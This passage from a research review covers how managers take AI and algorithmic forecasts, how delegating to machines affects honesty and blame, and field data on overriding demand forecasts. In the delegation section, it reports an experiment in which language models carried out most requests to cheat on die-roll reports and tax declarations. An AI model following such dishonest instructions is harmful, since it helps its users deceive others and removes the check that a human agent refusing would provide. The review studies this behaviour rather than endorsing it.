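Most of these participants were students or online workers, and the advice was a single number. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) tested something closer to the way managers now take advice. In that study, managers and executives talked either to ChatGPT or to each other.

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants looked at a recent chart of chip company Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own, and everyone made a second forecast. Çelebi gives the number of participants as "over 300", but the catalogue summary of the article by Parra-Moyano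 and colleagues gives "nearly 300", which is probably more accurate because the summary is closer to the source.

People who consulted ChatGPT and people who talked to colleagues began with similar expectations. The ChatGPT users then raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had become more accurate.

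Because participants were randomly assigned, the $7.31 difference between the groups' shifts is fairly convincing evidence that ChatGPT made people more optimistic than discussion did. The experiment can't show how either compares with thinking again alone, because, as Çelebi describes it, the "control group" was the discussion group and no group made a second forecast without advice.

The result on accuracy is weaker because it depends on how Nvidia's share price moved that month. Suppose both groups had started with an average forecast of $140. The ChatGPT group would have ended at $145.11 and the discussion group at $137.80. If the price a month later had been above about $141.46, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer. A one-month forecast for a single stock can't establish that managers generally forecast worse with a chatbot. To test that, researchers would need forecasts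 for many stocks, including some that had recently fallen, or, better still, for the sales and costs that managers forecast at work.

The researchers measured overconfidence by counting how many people gave a price with decimals. ChatGPT users became more likely to do so, and people in the discussions became less likely. Someone who writes $143.27 may be claiming more precision than they have, but they may also have copied the figure from the screen, and colleagues who compromise on a number tend to pick a round one. A better test would have asked each person for a range they were 80 per cent sure would contain the price, then checked how often it did.

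Çelebi lists five possible explanations for the results. ChatGPT may have projected the past rise forward, impressed people with detailed answers, made them feel they knew more than they did, and lacked the unease a person feels when looking at a steep chart. Discussion may have exposed people to other views and made them wary of looking naive. All five fit the results, and the experiment doesn't show which of them contributed. The chatbot also had no live market data, so a newer one that can search the news might have given different advice.

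### Extrapolation by language models

The idea that ChatGPT projected the rise forward has some independent support. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected performance over the following week. The model received 12 weeks of returns for each stock, with company names removed so that it couldn't use training data about what happened next.

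Like the human contestants, GPT-4o gave the most weight to the most recent weeks. But stocks that had just done well tended to do worse the following week, so the stocks it ranked highly tended to do badly. When Chen and colleagues presented the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow, they got very similar results, so the problem may extend to the figures that finance departments handle.

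In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the model ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked it to forecast the next month's return, in 500 randomly chosen cases. The average forecast was 2.0 per cent, compared with an average past return of 1.38 per cent and an actual outcome of 1.12 per cent. They also asked for a range that should contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time, but the model's ranges contained it in only about 69 per cent of cases. A range taken directly from the past returns, without the model, would have contained it 78 per cent of the time.

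The earlier version of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) cites survey results in which executives did far worse. Their 80 per cent ranges for the stock market as a whole contained the outcome only 36 per cent of the time. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a manager who copied GPT-4o's range might well have ended up less overconfident than if she had made up her own, so the chatbot may not explain all the overconfidence in the Nvidia experiment.

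Nobody has shown that extrapolation caused the $5.11 rise in managers' forecasts in the Nvidia experiment. The managers had been looking at a price chart, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less optimistic when shown charts of prices than charts of returns, which is another reason for caution. Repeating the experiment with a falling stock would help test the explanation, because a chatbot that extrapolates should then make people too pessimistic, while one that is simply optimistic should still raise their forecasts.

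Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the extrapolation by asking the model to reason step by step and telling it to avoid behavioural biases. Their most effective method was to have the model reflect on a well-known paper about investors' expectations and rewrite its own instructions, but this reduced the extrapolation by only about 30 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced similar forecasts for the market as a whole.

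A language model can also give a skewed recommendation even when its forecast is accurate. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models an irrelevant image and then asked them to choose between a safe and a risky investment. Pleasant images made the models 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the risky one. The images barely changed the models' estimates of the probability that the risky investment was good, which stayed close to the correct figure. Managers may therefore get sounder answers by asking a chatbot for probabilities than by asking it for recommendations.

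### How accurate the forecasts are now

Newer models have replaced all three models that Chen and colleagues tested, and forecasting ability varies a good deal with the task. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT models successfully predicted daily share returns from news headlines. An AI also reportedly won one of the forecasting site Metaculus's seasonal cups in 2026, beating keen human forecasters at estimating the probability of events in the news. But such a system may search for evidence and combine many attempts at each question, so a manager can infer little from its success about the answer she'd get by typing one question into an ordinary chatbot.

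The useful comparison for an algorithm's forecasts is with those a company's own managers would make, which are often bad. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years and rewarded them for accuracy. The forecasts were still biased and too precise, especially at smaller firms, so even an algorithm with obvious faults could improve on them.

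### Changing how people receive a forecast

If people abandon good models because they can't correct them, letting them make small corrections might help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; final journal version 2018) tested this idea on 288 people with an average age of 22. They had to predict how 20 real school pupils had done in a maths test. Participants learned that a model's predictions missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most of them then chose whether to use it.

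Only 32 per cent of participants chose to use the model's predictions when they had to accept them unchanged. The share rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. Participants who could adjust the predictions were more accurate and earned larger bonuses than those who had to use them unchanged or not at all. Those allowed to move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average.

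In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that about as many people chose the model when they could make only tiny changes to its forecasts as when they could make larger ones. People benefited from using a better forecast, whether or not their adjustments improved it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which adjustments often made forecasts worse, but they expected the gain from using the model to outweigh that loss of accuracy.

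People who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more forgiving of the model's errors and more willing to believe that it was better than they were. This is helpful when the model is better. But a company could misuse the finding by giving people token control over a poor model, which could make them just as satisfied and keep them relying on it for longer.

Another remedy is to make people commit to an estimate before they see the machine's. This gives them something to compare it with and leaves a record of what they thought. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on a task about choosing healthier ingredients for meals, along with other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation, but they liked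 these designs least. Making an estimate first doesn't always help, however. Everyone in the Nvidia experiment wrote down a private forecast first, and the ChatGPT users still revised theirs in the wrong direction.

Explanations of AI recommendations have a mixed record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI recommendations, with or without reasons, on questions such as whether a review was positive. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation helps a planner only if it lets her tell a good forecast from a bad one, for instance by showing that the forecast leaves out next month's promotion. An explanation that only sounds sensible may lead her to accept a bad forecast.

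### Combining a person's judgement with an AI's

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by about 0.23 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in decision tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI, but made results worse when the AI was better.

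The planner's case shows how both halves of this can be true. Her errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the software's have one of 10. If she gives the forecast a weight of 0.35, as people typically do with advice from another person, her final errors will have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{(0.65 \times 20)^2 + (0.35 \times 10)^2} \approx 13.5.$$

The software has helped her, but the company would have done better to use the software's forecast unchanged. She improves on that forecast only if she gives it a weight between 0.6 and 1. At the best weight, 0.8, the error falls to about 8.9. Her judgement is therefore useful even though she is much less accurate than the software, provided she knows how much less accurate she is. She can learn that only from a record of her own first estimates, the software's forecasts and the actual sales.

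## Experiments on delegation, honesty and blame

A manager who would be ashamed to double the price of bottled water during a flood may feel less ashamed if her pricing system does it, and her customers may blame her less. Economists test both possibilities with games in which one player can gain money at another's expense. The first experiments studied people who delegated to other people, and their results provide a baseline for judging how delegating to a machine differs.

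### Delegating to another person

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which players called principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to choose the agents who shared least, according to a later paper, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Principals could therefore get a selfish result without choosing or requesting it, and agents could tell themselves that they were only doing what the principal wanted.

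In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegating a decision also shifts the blame for it. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decider, a deputy and two receivers. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. An unfair split gave the decider and the deputy 9 points each and the receivers 1 each. The decider could choose a split or hand the choice to the deputy, who couldn't refuse it. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the other players, and these deductions measured blame.

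In another version, the decider could hand the choice to a computerised die instead. Everyone knew the die had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The deputy, after the decider delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decider, in the version with a die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
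| The die, after the decider delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Deciders who handed the choice to the deputy were punished about 69 per cent less, although the two gained equally from the unfair split. Deciders seem to have expected this, as 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish and only 17 per cent when they couldn't. Those who delegated earned 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split themselves and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. When students played ten rounds, receivers became no harsher towards deciders who delegated.

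The die is the closest thing to software in this experiment, because it has nothing to gain. Delegating to it reduced the decider's punishment by about 36 per cent, less than delegating to a person did. Some of that leniency was reasonable, since accepting a 40 per cent risk of an unfair split isn't as bad as choosing one.

An intermediary can be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) gave some intermediaries a choice between two unfair splits. Receivers punished these intermediaries more than when the first player chose an unfair split directly. This extra punishment did not occur when the intermediary could only start a random draw. A planner whose screen offers two harmful options and an "accept" button is in much the same position as the intermediaries given two unfair splits. This position resembles Elish's moral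 crumple zone.

Blame doesn't always shift, however. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott let a spokesperson announce the decider's unfair split. When shifting blame was possible, receivers punished both the decider and the spokesperson more often and more heavily than when the decider announced the split. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

### Giving instructions to a machine

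To find out whether people cheat more through a machine than in person, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed 597 Americans ten die rolls on a screen. Participants earned the number they reported in cents, so honest reports brought in 35 cents and ten sixes brought in 60. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

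- **Rules.** The participant stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples.** The participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One was honest, one sometimes inflated the rolls, and one contained only sixes.
- **A goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction was available, and their results were almost the same.

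| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through rules | about 75% |
| Through examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues predicted that examples and goals would reduce honesty, because they let people benefit from a lie without spelling it out. They did not expect honesty to fall to 75 per cent with explicit rules.

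Six of the dial's seven settings counted as cheating, so someone who turned it at random would be counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the lowest figure of 15 per cent. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with differently worded labels, and when they analysed the numbers reported instead of counting honest people. Neither check rules out careless dial-turning, so the 15 per cent doesn't prove that nearly everyone else meant to cheat.

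A manager who tells a pricing system to "maximise profit" is using something like the dial. To raise the price of water by rule, she would have to write "when there is a flood, double the price", and she would see that sentence, as might a colleague. Given only a goal, the software could arrive at the same policy from sales data showing that people in flooded areas keep buying at higher prices, without anyone having to write it down. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms, set to maximise profit, that prompted drivers to relocate in order to create surge pricing artificially.

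The comparison isn't exact, because lying was the only way to raise profit in the die-roll game. Anyone who thought about the dial could work out that "maximize profit" meant lying. A company can raise profit in many honest ways, and its manager may not foresee that the software will find a dishonest one. She may intend less harm than the participants did and still cause it. Adding rules to the goal would help. Zara's system, for example, barred price rises during the clearance sale.

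### When the instructions are in plain language

Language models let people delegate to a machine in the same words they would use with a person. In a third experiment, 390 participants wrote die-roll instructions for both a machine and a person. About 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues found no significant evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

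A fourth experiment did find a small difference between what people asked of machines and of human agents. Participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. In these experiments, the kind of instruction affected people's requests far more than whether the agent was a machine.

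Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks, even though they earned more if they followed their instructions. Language models carried out about 95 per cent of these requests in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. These were older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so today's rates may differ. The most effective remedy was to end the user's instructions with an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, which a company can do only if it foresees the misconduct.

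An analyst who refuses to distort a figure may stop a bad decision before the company acts on it. A company that replaces her with software loses that check, even if its managers' requests are no more dishonest than before.

Delegation can also make people behave better. In a collective-risk game, group members must give up some of their own money to avert a loss that would affect them all. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperate more in this game when they act through artificial agents. This may be because choosing an agent beforehand commits a player to a plan. The incentives also differ from those in the die-roll task, since a selfish player in this game risks sharing in the loss.

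### Sharing a decision with a machine

A manager may feel less responsible for a decision she shares with software, even if she asks for nothing dishonest. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, tested this on 399 people in Jena, mostly students. A participant deciding alone could take 6 units of money and leave a recipient with 1, or take 5 and leave the recipient with 5. In a second version, two people decided, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third, participants knew that a computer had replaced one of the two deciders and that it chose each option as often as human players had earlier.

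The deciders then rated their responsibility and guilt on scales from 0 to 100. Those with a machine partner felt 2.4 points less responsible for the outcome than those with a human partner, and 0.9 points more guilty about an unequal split. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference in how often the two groups chose selfishly.

Despite this null result, participants did feel less responsible when they shared the decision with a machine than when they decided alone. Those who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible than those with a human partner and about 16 points more than those with a machine partner. But guilt and selfish choices did not differ significantly even between people who decided alone and those who shared the decision with another person, so feeling less responsible may not have changed what participants did.

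An earlier conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, but the 2019 journal article reports no such effect when comparing machine and human partners. The experiment used a transparent machine that copied human behaviour, so it can't show how people feel about sharing a decision with software they don't understand.

### Blame for what a machine does

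Other people may judge a delegating manager more leniently than she judges herself. A laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) suggests that decision-makers avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. Bartling and Fischbacher found the opposite with the die, since delegating to it shifted less blame than delegating to a deputy. Perhaps the results differ because people expect a machine, unlike a die, to be good at its job.

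People can be lenient about the result of a delegated decision and still disapprove of the choice to delegate. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people had to delegate a decision that affected someone else. Only 27 per cent chose an algorithm over a person, although the algorithm exactly reproduced earlier human behaviour. Observers also rewarded delegation to a person more than delegation to a computer, whatever the outcome. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), a preprint of the later paper, cites other work that found a similar reluctance, including in financial decisions with moral undertones.

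Advice from a machine seems to offer less protection than delegation. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) found that people punished selfish deciders equally whether the advice had come from an AI or a human. They considered those who followed the AI more responsible than those who followed a human. Selfish advice from either source did earn deciders some leniency. A manager who follows a harmful recommendation from an algorithm might therefore expect some leniency, but no more than if a consultant had made it.

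In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people saw AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, even though they strongly regarded the assistants as tools. Active assistants received more credit than blame, which would make them poor scapegoats for a company.

### Seen and unseen people

Coeckelbergh's argument about moral distance implies that people should behave better when they know who their decisions affect. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, offers some support. Participants divided money with a machine partner and were almost twice as willing to share when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings as when they had no information about who would benefit.

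Decades earlier, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had tested how physical distance from a victim affects obedience, in experiments he describes in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). An experimenter ordered participants to give a man what they believed were electric shocks. About 65 per cent went to the maximum shock when the man was in another room, compared with 40 per cent when he was in the same room.

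The effect of adding personal details to information about distant people is less certain. *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) found that people gave more to one identified child than to victims described by statistics. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found no such difference. A finance director might therefore care more if her dashboard reminded her that people work at the factory, but adding their photographs might make no further difference.

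### From small games to company decisions

Someone who cheated as much as possible in the die-roll experiment gained 25 cents and risked nothing, whereas an executive may gain millions and risk her career or prosecution. Larger rewards might make her less honest and larger penalties more honest, and the game can't show which effect would be stronger. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which would matter much more to her than to an anonymous participant. She also works with colleagues and lawyers who can object.

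After trying both ways of doing the task, 74 per cent of the participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. A country manager or planner rarely has that option once the company has bought a system.

Using professionals as subjects would remove only part of the problem. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, paid 128 employees of a large bank according to the coin tosses they reported. Those first asked about their jobs reported winning 58 per cent of tosses, while those asked about other things reported winning 52 per cent. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, did not find the same effect when they tested bankers in other countries. It seems that even experienced bankers don't represent bankers in general, let alone executives in other industries.

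### Whether accountability restores attention

Managers also usually have to explain their decisions to others. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether this makes people check a machine more carefully. Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction, while other instruments gave correct readings. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

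In *Automation Bias* (1998), by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a company could make people as careful by demanding explanations.

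The effect of accountability also depends on whether people must justify how they made a decision (process accountability) or are judged only on its result (outcome accountability). In *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), people who had invested in a product that then did badly were less inclined to keep putting money into it if they expected to be assessed on how they made their decisions than if they expected to be assessed on the results. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, adds that accountability encourages self-critical thought mainly when people learn of it before they commit themselves and don't know what their audience wants to hear. A planner who knows that her boss likes the new forecasting system, for example, can satisfy him by agreeing with its forecasts.

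Judging people on results can also make them follow a forecast they doubt. Suppose a planner has heard that a large customer may leave, and thinks her own figure has a 60 per cent chance of being closer than the software's. If her boss treated all misses alike, she should use her own figure. But suppose he cuts her bonus by £10,000 when an override fails and by only £4,000 when she followed the software and it was wrong, because anyone would have done the same. The expected cost to her is $0.4 \times 10{,}000 = £4{,}000$ if she overrides the software and $0.6 \times 4{,}000 = £2{,}400$ if she follows it. She would have to be more than 71 per cent sure of her figure for overriding to have the lower expected cost.

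The problem arises when a manager is judged on results but can excuse a failure by saying she followed the software. If her boss also asked how she had decided, the news about the customer would count in her favour after a failed override, and against her if she had ignored it and followed the software. Process accountability can recreate the problem, though, if the approved process is to accept the forecast.

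Process accountability does not always lead to more accurate judgement either. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgement when each piece of information had a separate effect on the answer, but not when the pieces interacted. For *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their results forecast more accurately than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability was better at getting people to share useful knowledge, and combining the two kept some of both advantages.

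The tournament scored each person on many questions, so good and bad luck could even out. Likewise, a boss can learn a lot from the results of a planner who forecasts hundreds of products every month. A director who closes one factory produces only one result, so her board will learn more by asking what she knew and why she acted on it than from the result.

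## Field data on managers who override forecasts

When a planner forecasts hundreds of products every month and her company keeps the software's original forecasts alongside her final ones, researchers can compare both with actual sales. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes such records from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food manufacturer, a subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical firm and a maker of own-label cleaning products. The researchers collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers approved the final numbers.

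### How often managers change forecasts, and why

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes changing a statistical forecast as the most common way companies bring judgement into forecasting. At the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, staff changed an average of 75 per cent of forecasts. The food manufacturer had bought expensive forecasting software, and its staff changed 91 per cent. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to produce each week and changed only about 8 per cent of them. Because the retailer supplied most of the data, the share for all forecasts combined was much lower than the average across companies. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues on the same companies, reports that managers changed only 19 per cent of 66,068 forecasts.

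*Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, by Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, gives four reasons why managers override forecasts. They may know about a coming event, such as a promotion or strike. They may want the forecast to match a budget or target that senior managers have set. They may want to feel that the forecast is theirs, especially if they distrust the software. Or they may mistake random movements in sales for a pattern.

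Only the first of these gives the company a better estimate of demand, and it can be hard to tell from the others. People at the review meetings had an explanation for almost every movement in the sales graph. One said that sales had risen because customers were stocking up before a price increase. The same thing had not happened the year before, and the explanation for that was high interest rates and uncertainty. Both explanations may have been true, but someone who can explain every movement will always have a reason to change the forecast.

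Budget politics is probably common too. In an earlier study cited in the working paper, 92 per cent of product managers at a multinational thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) lists optimism and a large error in the previous forecast among the triggers for changing a forecast.

The order of the agenda may also affect which forecasts managers change. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at such meetings change more of the forecasts they see early, then get tired and approve the rest with little scrutiny. This is only an anecdote, but any company with dated minutes could check it.

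### Which overrides improve accuracy

An override can help without being exact. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units and the company sells 120. Any final forecast between 100 and 140 is closer than the software's. Petropoulos and colleagues express this as a ratio:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{final forecast} - \text{software's forecast}}{\text{actual sales} - \text{software's forecast}}.$$

A perfect override has a $\beta$ of 1. Any value between 0 and 2 means the override improved the forecast, and a negative value means the manager moved the forecast in the wrong direction. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software forecasts 600, the manager raises this to 650, and sales are 580. The override has a $\beta$ of $50/(-20) = -2.5$, and it increased the error from 20 units to 70.

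*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the main study of the four companies, found that overrides improved accuracy on average in three of them. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

The working paper shows how often managers at least chose the right direction. It defines a large change as one bigger than the median change of its kind at that company.

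| Share of overrides in the right direction | Small increase | Large increase | Small decrease | Large decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin think large changes do better because planners make them only when they have good information, knowing that senior managers will notice if a big change goes wrong. Many small changes are tweaks to show that the planner has looked at the forecast. The researchers attribute the poor record of increases to optimism, often encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They also considered whether managers had expected the right events too early. If so, an increase that was wrong one month should have been right the next. But when managers followed a wrong-direction override with another increase, 43 per cent of those increases were also wrong.

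Two things may exaggerate the difference between increases and decreases. The researchers measured errors as a percentage of actual sales, which penalises high forecasts more. Forecasting 150 and selling 100 is an error of 50 per cent, while forecasting 100 and selling 150 is an error of 33 per cent. A company that lowers its forecast may also stock less, and because it can't sell more than it has, the lower forecast will look right. Neither effect seems large enough to explain why half of the retailer's increases were in the wrong direction.

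The retailer's increases doubled the average error, from 32 to 65 per cent, because its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than how much they expected to sell. In the shop example at the start of this report, they would have entered a forecast of about 1,135, although expected demand was 1,000. Wanting extra stock was reasonable, but they had never worked out how much they needed, and a colleague who mistook the figure for expected sales could plan badly.

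In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) cite experiments in which the company's target for avoiding empty shelves still influenced forecasters' estimates, even though they were told to give the most likely demand and earned more for accuracy. In the paper's new experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, a high target led to more over-forecasting when the product was on promotion.

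### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the change in error produced by one step in the forecasting process. To calculate it, a company needs the error after each step, starting with a naive forecast that repeats the last period's sales. Suppose the naive forecast misses by 20 per cent on average, the statistical model by 14 per cent and the managers' final forecast by 16 per cent. The model reduced the error by 6 percentage points, and the managers' override then raised it by 2. A company that compared only the final forecast with the naive one would see a 4-point improvement and might well credit the managers for it.

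The working paper reports all three errors for the four companies, so we can do the same calculation with real forecasts. The table shows the average percentage errors for the forecasts managers changed, and the percentage points each step gained or lost.

| Forecasts | Naive | Software | Final | Added by software | Added by managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 39.8 | 29.1 | 39.6 | +10.7 | −10.5 |
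| Manufacturers, lowered | 41.4 | 46.9 | 26.6 | −5.5 | +20.3 |
| Retailer, raised | 27.6 | 32.1 | 64.9 | −4.5 | −32.8 |
| Retailer, lowered | 24.5 | 40.9 | 28.5 | −16.4 | +12.4 |

The manufacturers' managers made forecasts much more accurate when they lowered them, but lost almost all of the software's gain in accuracy when they raised them. The retailer's staff also improved the forecasts they lowered, but much of their skill went into correcting a poor system, and the company would have had better forecasts still if it had used last week's sales as the forecast.

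The manufacturers' increases to forecasts reduced the median error from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent, but a minority of very large misses raised the mean error by 10.5 points. A company that could prevent those misses would want to keep the other increases. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning all increases would have raised the managers' average contribution at the three manufacturers from 3.6 points to more than 20, but they consider a ban unrealistic for most companies because promotions do raise sales.

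Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, though results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, give a range of 16.5 to 84.4 per cent for improvements in value added, presumably meaning the share of products that improved. Upward overrides were again more likely to reduce accuracy, and large downward overrides usually improved it.

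The pooled study also casts doubt on the usual justification for overrides, that managers know things the software doesn't. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of such information. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little help in predicting demand. The managers may still have known something useful, such as that a promotion was planned, but misjudged its effect, which would be easier to correct. For example, if a planner's increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been, software can halve the next one. The researchers tested a procedure for removing bias from the managers' final forecasts, and it improved them.

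### From accuracy to profit

A more accurate forecast does not always increase profit. A shop loses more by running out of a bestseller than by misjudging a product that hardly sells, though both errors may count equally in the average forecast error. To find out whether overrides increase profit, a company has to allow them for some products and not for others.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Saravanan Kesavan, Tarun Kushwaha and Dayton Steele, reports a large experiment at a chain of spare parts shops. An algorithm used demand forecasts to manage the chain's stock. It ran without human intervention for some products, while for others the merchants, the managers responsible for a range of products, could first adjust the forecast. Profit was on average 4.92 per cent higher for the products whose forecasts merchants could adjust.

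The experiment covered 17,476 products but only 24 merchants, according to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. The two groups of products had similar profit margins, stock levels and suppliers before the experiment. The merchants' advantage held up in seven alternative analyses, such as one that left out products with no sales, but its size varied several-fold, so the direction of the result is more certain than the exact percentage.

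Nearly all the benefit came from a small share of the products. The next table ranks products by the previous year's gross margin and shows the effect of the merchants' involvement on profit, in standard deviations.

| Products | Share of total gross margin | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 62% | +0.50 |
| Second tenth | 21% | +0.23 |
| Third tenth | 8% | +0.07 |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 6% | no clear effect |
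| Seventh and eighth tenths | 2% | −0.04 and −0.03 |
| Bottom fifth | 0.5% | no clear effect |

If merchants had reviewed only the top fifth, the company would have kept about 97 per cent of the total gain. Instead, among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82 per cent of the high-margin half and 79 per cent of the low-margin half, although their changes to the low-margin half brought no detectable profit.

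Merchants also helped far more with growing products than with established ones. For the growing products, of which there were only 521, merchants cut the average squared error, adjusted for the number of shops, from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error was almost the same with or without them (2.25 and 2.26), yet profit still rose on those with high margins. The merchants' forecasts were somewhat more accurate for these high-margin products and, if anything, less accurate for low-margin ones. These differences roughly cancelled out in the average error but not in the profits.

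Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an override reduces the random part of a forecast's error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the software's error and $\eta$ the merchant's change. The variance of the final error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta).$$

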